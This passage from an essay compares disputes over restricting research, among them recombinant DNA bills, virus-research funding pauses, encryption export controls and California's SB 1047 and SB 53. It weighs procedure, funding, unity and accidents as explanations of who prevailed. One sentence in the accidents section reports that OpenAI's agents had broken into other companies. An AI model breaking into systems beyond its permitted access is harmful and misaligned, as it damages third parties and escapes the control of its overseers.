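Courts mattered only in the dispute over encryption software, and even there the government changed its rules before any final judgment forced it to. No court determined the outcome of the recombinant DNA bills, the American funding restrictions or SB 1047. In 2013 a Dutch court ruled against Fouchier's employer in a case about his export licence, but the American board had voted to let him publish more than a year earlier.

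Unity within a community explains the outcomes even less well. AI researchers were openly split over SB 1047, but the bill's opponents still got the veto they wanted. A third of the NSABB members who voted on Fouchier's paper opposed publication, but it was still published. Microbiologists were closer to agreement in 2025, when 40 organisations signed ASM's letter, but the government then adopted a broader definition than the one they had complained about.

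Researchers can also agree partly to appear united. On the last evening at Asilomar, lawyers warned the scientists about liability and outside regulation. Fredrickson wrote that the warnings made them more determined to unite and show that they could finish what they had started. Only four or five people voted against the final statement the next day, among them Lederberg, James Watson and Stanley Cohen. Cohen protested that he could not support a text whose wording he had not seen.

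The outcomes depended more on how many people had to agree before a restriction took effect. A federal law on recombinant DNA needed approval from both chambers of Congress and the president, and SB 1047 needed the governor's signature, so opponents could block either one by winning at a single stage. The White House could pause virus funding by itself, and critics of the pause then had to persuade the officials who had made the decision. Export controls on encryption were already in force, and removing them took more than two decades and the help of the software industry.

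A 1978 episode suggests how much procedure mattered. With the bills stalled, Kennedy and Senator Adlai Stevenson III asked the health secretary, Joseph Califano, to impose the NIH rules on everyone under an existing public-health law. According to Chira, Califano's lawyers advised that this might exceed his authority. If they had advised otherwise, companies might have come under binding federal rules without a vote in Congress.

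This explanation also has exceptions. Officials needed no new law to impose secrecy orders on two inventions in 1978, but they lifted both after protests. SB 53 needed Newsom's signature, as SB 1047 had, and got it, probably because it was milder and followed advice he had asked for.

### Virologists and AI researchers

Virologists depend far more on public grants than AI companies, which pay for their own research. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, LeRoy Walters noted that American industry's spending on health research tripled between 1986 and 1995, to $18.6 billion, and overtook federal spending. But companies mostly pay for work that could lead to a product. Research on how a virus might become more transmissible rarely does, so a virologist who loses an NIH grant has few other sources of funding.

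AI researchers also have wealthier allies. Google, Meta and several investors opposed SB 1047, whereas no large drug company signed ASM's letter. Drug companies may have seen little reason to sign because, as CIDRAP noted, the 2026 policy does not ban the development of essential medical products. The journalist Daniel Greenberg, who wrote critically about the politics of American science, worried that scientists who kept out of politics were drifting into partnership with industry, often at the expense of scientific integrity. Some professors signed the SB 1047 veto letter without mentioning their companies, which gives his complaint some support.

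Greenberg wrote mainly about how scientists had prospered while staying out of elections. *Scientists at the Federal Trough* (Rankin 2002) quotes his description of science as "a deliberately nonpolitical enterprise" in a system that rewards campaigning and fund-raising. The one large exception he found was in 1964, when a group of eminent scientists attacked Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, in a radio discussion. According to a review of Greenberg's book in *American Scientist*, he believed this attack later contributed to President Nixon's decision to dismantle the President's Science Advisory Committee.

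Scientists stayed out of elections but still lobbied. Pederson recalls in *Scientists Lobbying Congress* that biomedical scientists formed a delegation in 1977 to ask Congress for more money. When Republicans took control of the House in 1995 and planned deep cuts to civilian science, Greenberg urged scientists to enter politics. They did not, and he later admitted that their budgets had ended up larger than ever (quoted by the American science writers' association, NASW, 2002).

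That approach depended on both parties supporting science, and they had good reason to support it when Greenberg's book appeared. Steven Shapin's review in the London Review of Books cited surveys in which 85% of Americans said science made the world a better place. Virologists lost much of this bipartisan support after 2020, when confidence in scientists fell sharply among Republicans. The dispute over AI has not yet divided the parties as clearly. A Democrat wrote SB 1047, other Democrats attacked it, and a Democratic governor vetoed it.

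Both fields are divided, which left politicians free to choose between the two camps, and the outcomes differed. Bengio and Hinton supported the bill, and nobody could dismiss them as outsiders because they had helped to invent modern AI. Newsom still vetoed it, and he needed only some respected researchers on his side to defend that decision. The officials who restricted virus research could likewise point to Lipsitch, Relman and other respected critics.

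Accidents probably account for more of the contrast. The 2014 pause followed accidents at government laboratories, and the 2025 order followed a pandemic that many Americans blamed on research. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, his critics could not point to a comparable AI accident. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into other companies. If a future AI accident kills people, AI researchers may be in much the same position as virologists, though with more money behind them.

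### The limits of eight cases

Eight disputes are too few to separate these explanations. Merit, money, courts and unity can each be present or absent, which gives 16 combinations, twice the number of cases. The procedural explanation has a further weakness, because it is easy to find a rule that fits eight results that are already known.

The disputes were also not independent, since Relman and Osterholm appear in more than one of them and an opponent of SB 1047 compared the bill to the old encryption controls. Nearly all the decisions were American, and presidents and governors elsewhere have different powers. Public disputes are a biased sample, because historians may never notice a restriction that researchers accepted without complaint or persuaded an official to drop before anyone announced it.

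Even who prevailed is open to argument. The biologists defeated every federal bill, but they still had to follow the NIH rules, which they had asked for themselves. Jasanoff and two colleagues argue in *CRISPR Democracy*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, that Asilomar's organisers narrowed the debate to the risks that scientists knew best. On that view, the biologists' largest success was narrowing the debate before Congress had a bill to consider.

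Winning may also harm a research community much later. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking responsibility* argues that self-regulation of the Asilomar kind protected scientists' autonomy for a time but eventually produced distrust. This is possible but hard to test, because decades passed between Asilomar and the collapse in virologists' standing, and the pandemic is a more obvious cause.

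A better study would start with every restriction that officials seriously considered, including those that nobody fought. Comparing state bills would be more practical, because many legislatures consider similar ones at about the same time, as Florida and Wisconsin did in 2023. With twenty or thirty such bills, researchers could begin to measure how much difference a university's opposition makes.
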